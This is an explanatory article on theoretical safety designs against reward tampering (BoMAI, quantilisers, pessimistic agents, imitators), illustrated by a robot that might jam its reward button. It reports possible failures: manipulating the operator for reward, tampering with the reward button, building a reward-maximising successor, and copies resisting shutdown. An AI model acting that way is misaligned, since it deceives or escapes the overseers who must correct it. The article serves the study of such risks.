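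The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate dangerous hypothesis needs more memory than the true one. As designers strengthen the penalty on memory, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who explores for it, and it calls on the mentor less and less often.

The guarantee holds only in the long run, so BoMAI could act on a dangerous hypothesis early on. It may also manipulate the operator inside the room to get a higher reward. The protection also prevents BoMAI from acting freely in the world. For example, it could suggest how to clear a building of rubbish, but it couldn't spend a month clearing it. Like AIXI, BoMAI is a theoretical design that would need far too much computation to run.

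### Quantilisation

A quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what a person would do. It ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top few per cent, keeping their relative probabilities. This avoids always picking the top-ranked action, which might rank first only because of an error in the reward.

If it picks from the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was for the person. Suppose a person in the robot's place would jam the button in one decision out of 10,000:

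| Actions the robot picks from | Highest possible chance of jamming the button |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 10% |
| Top 0.01% | 100% |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even if you can't tell which apple is rotten. But designers can seem to improve performance by narrowing the share of actions the system chooses from, until the system fails, possibly without much warning. The risk also adds up, so if the robot has a 1% chance of jamming the button on each decision, it has a 63% chance of jamming it at least once in 100 decisions.

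A quantiliser also has no particular reason to build other quantilisers, so it might write a successor program that maximises reward. Setting the cut-off is also difficult. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a version whose designers must supply the cut-off, and leaves open when an agent could safely adjust it itself.

### Pessimism and imitation

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result any of its plausible hypotheses predicts. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses, one in which cans bring reward and one in which button presses do. Working brings a reward of 0.5 per step under both, while holding down the button brings 0 under the first and 1 under the second. The worst case is 0.5 for working and 0 for the button, so the robot keeps working. It doesn't test the button to find out which hypothesis is true, and Cohen's argument depends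 on the agent running that test.

Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before, given an assumption about its hypotheses. But almost any new action looks bad under some hypothesis, so the agent could end up doing very little. Their agent therefore sometimes hands control to a mentor, whose performance it eventually matches or exceeds. The protection also depends on the cans hypothesis remaining plausible enough for the agent to consider it. Cohen told interviewers that "something's not working" in his attempt to put pessimism into practice. He found it tricky to make the agent's model run efficiently while still estimating values well.

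An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that, so it needs no reward signal. An accurate imitator of someone clearing rubbish would jam the button no more often than that person does. The drawback is that the imitator learns human methods. Cohen describes reinforcement learning as the approach for people who want an AI to achieve a long-term goal and "don't just want to imitate a human doing that".

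Imitators can also copy the wrong thing. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent that sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people like to acquire them, and starts turning the universe into paperclips. Even an accurate imitator could be dangerous at scale. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that had learned only human goals and ways of thinking could still surpass people, because it could communicate faster and run many copies of itself. If the copies had the human instinct for self-preservation, they too would have a reason to resist shutdown.
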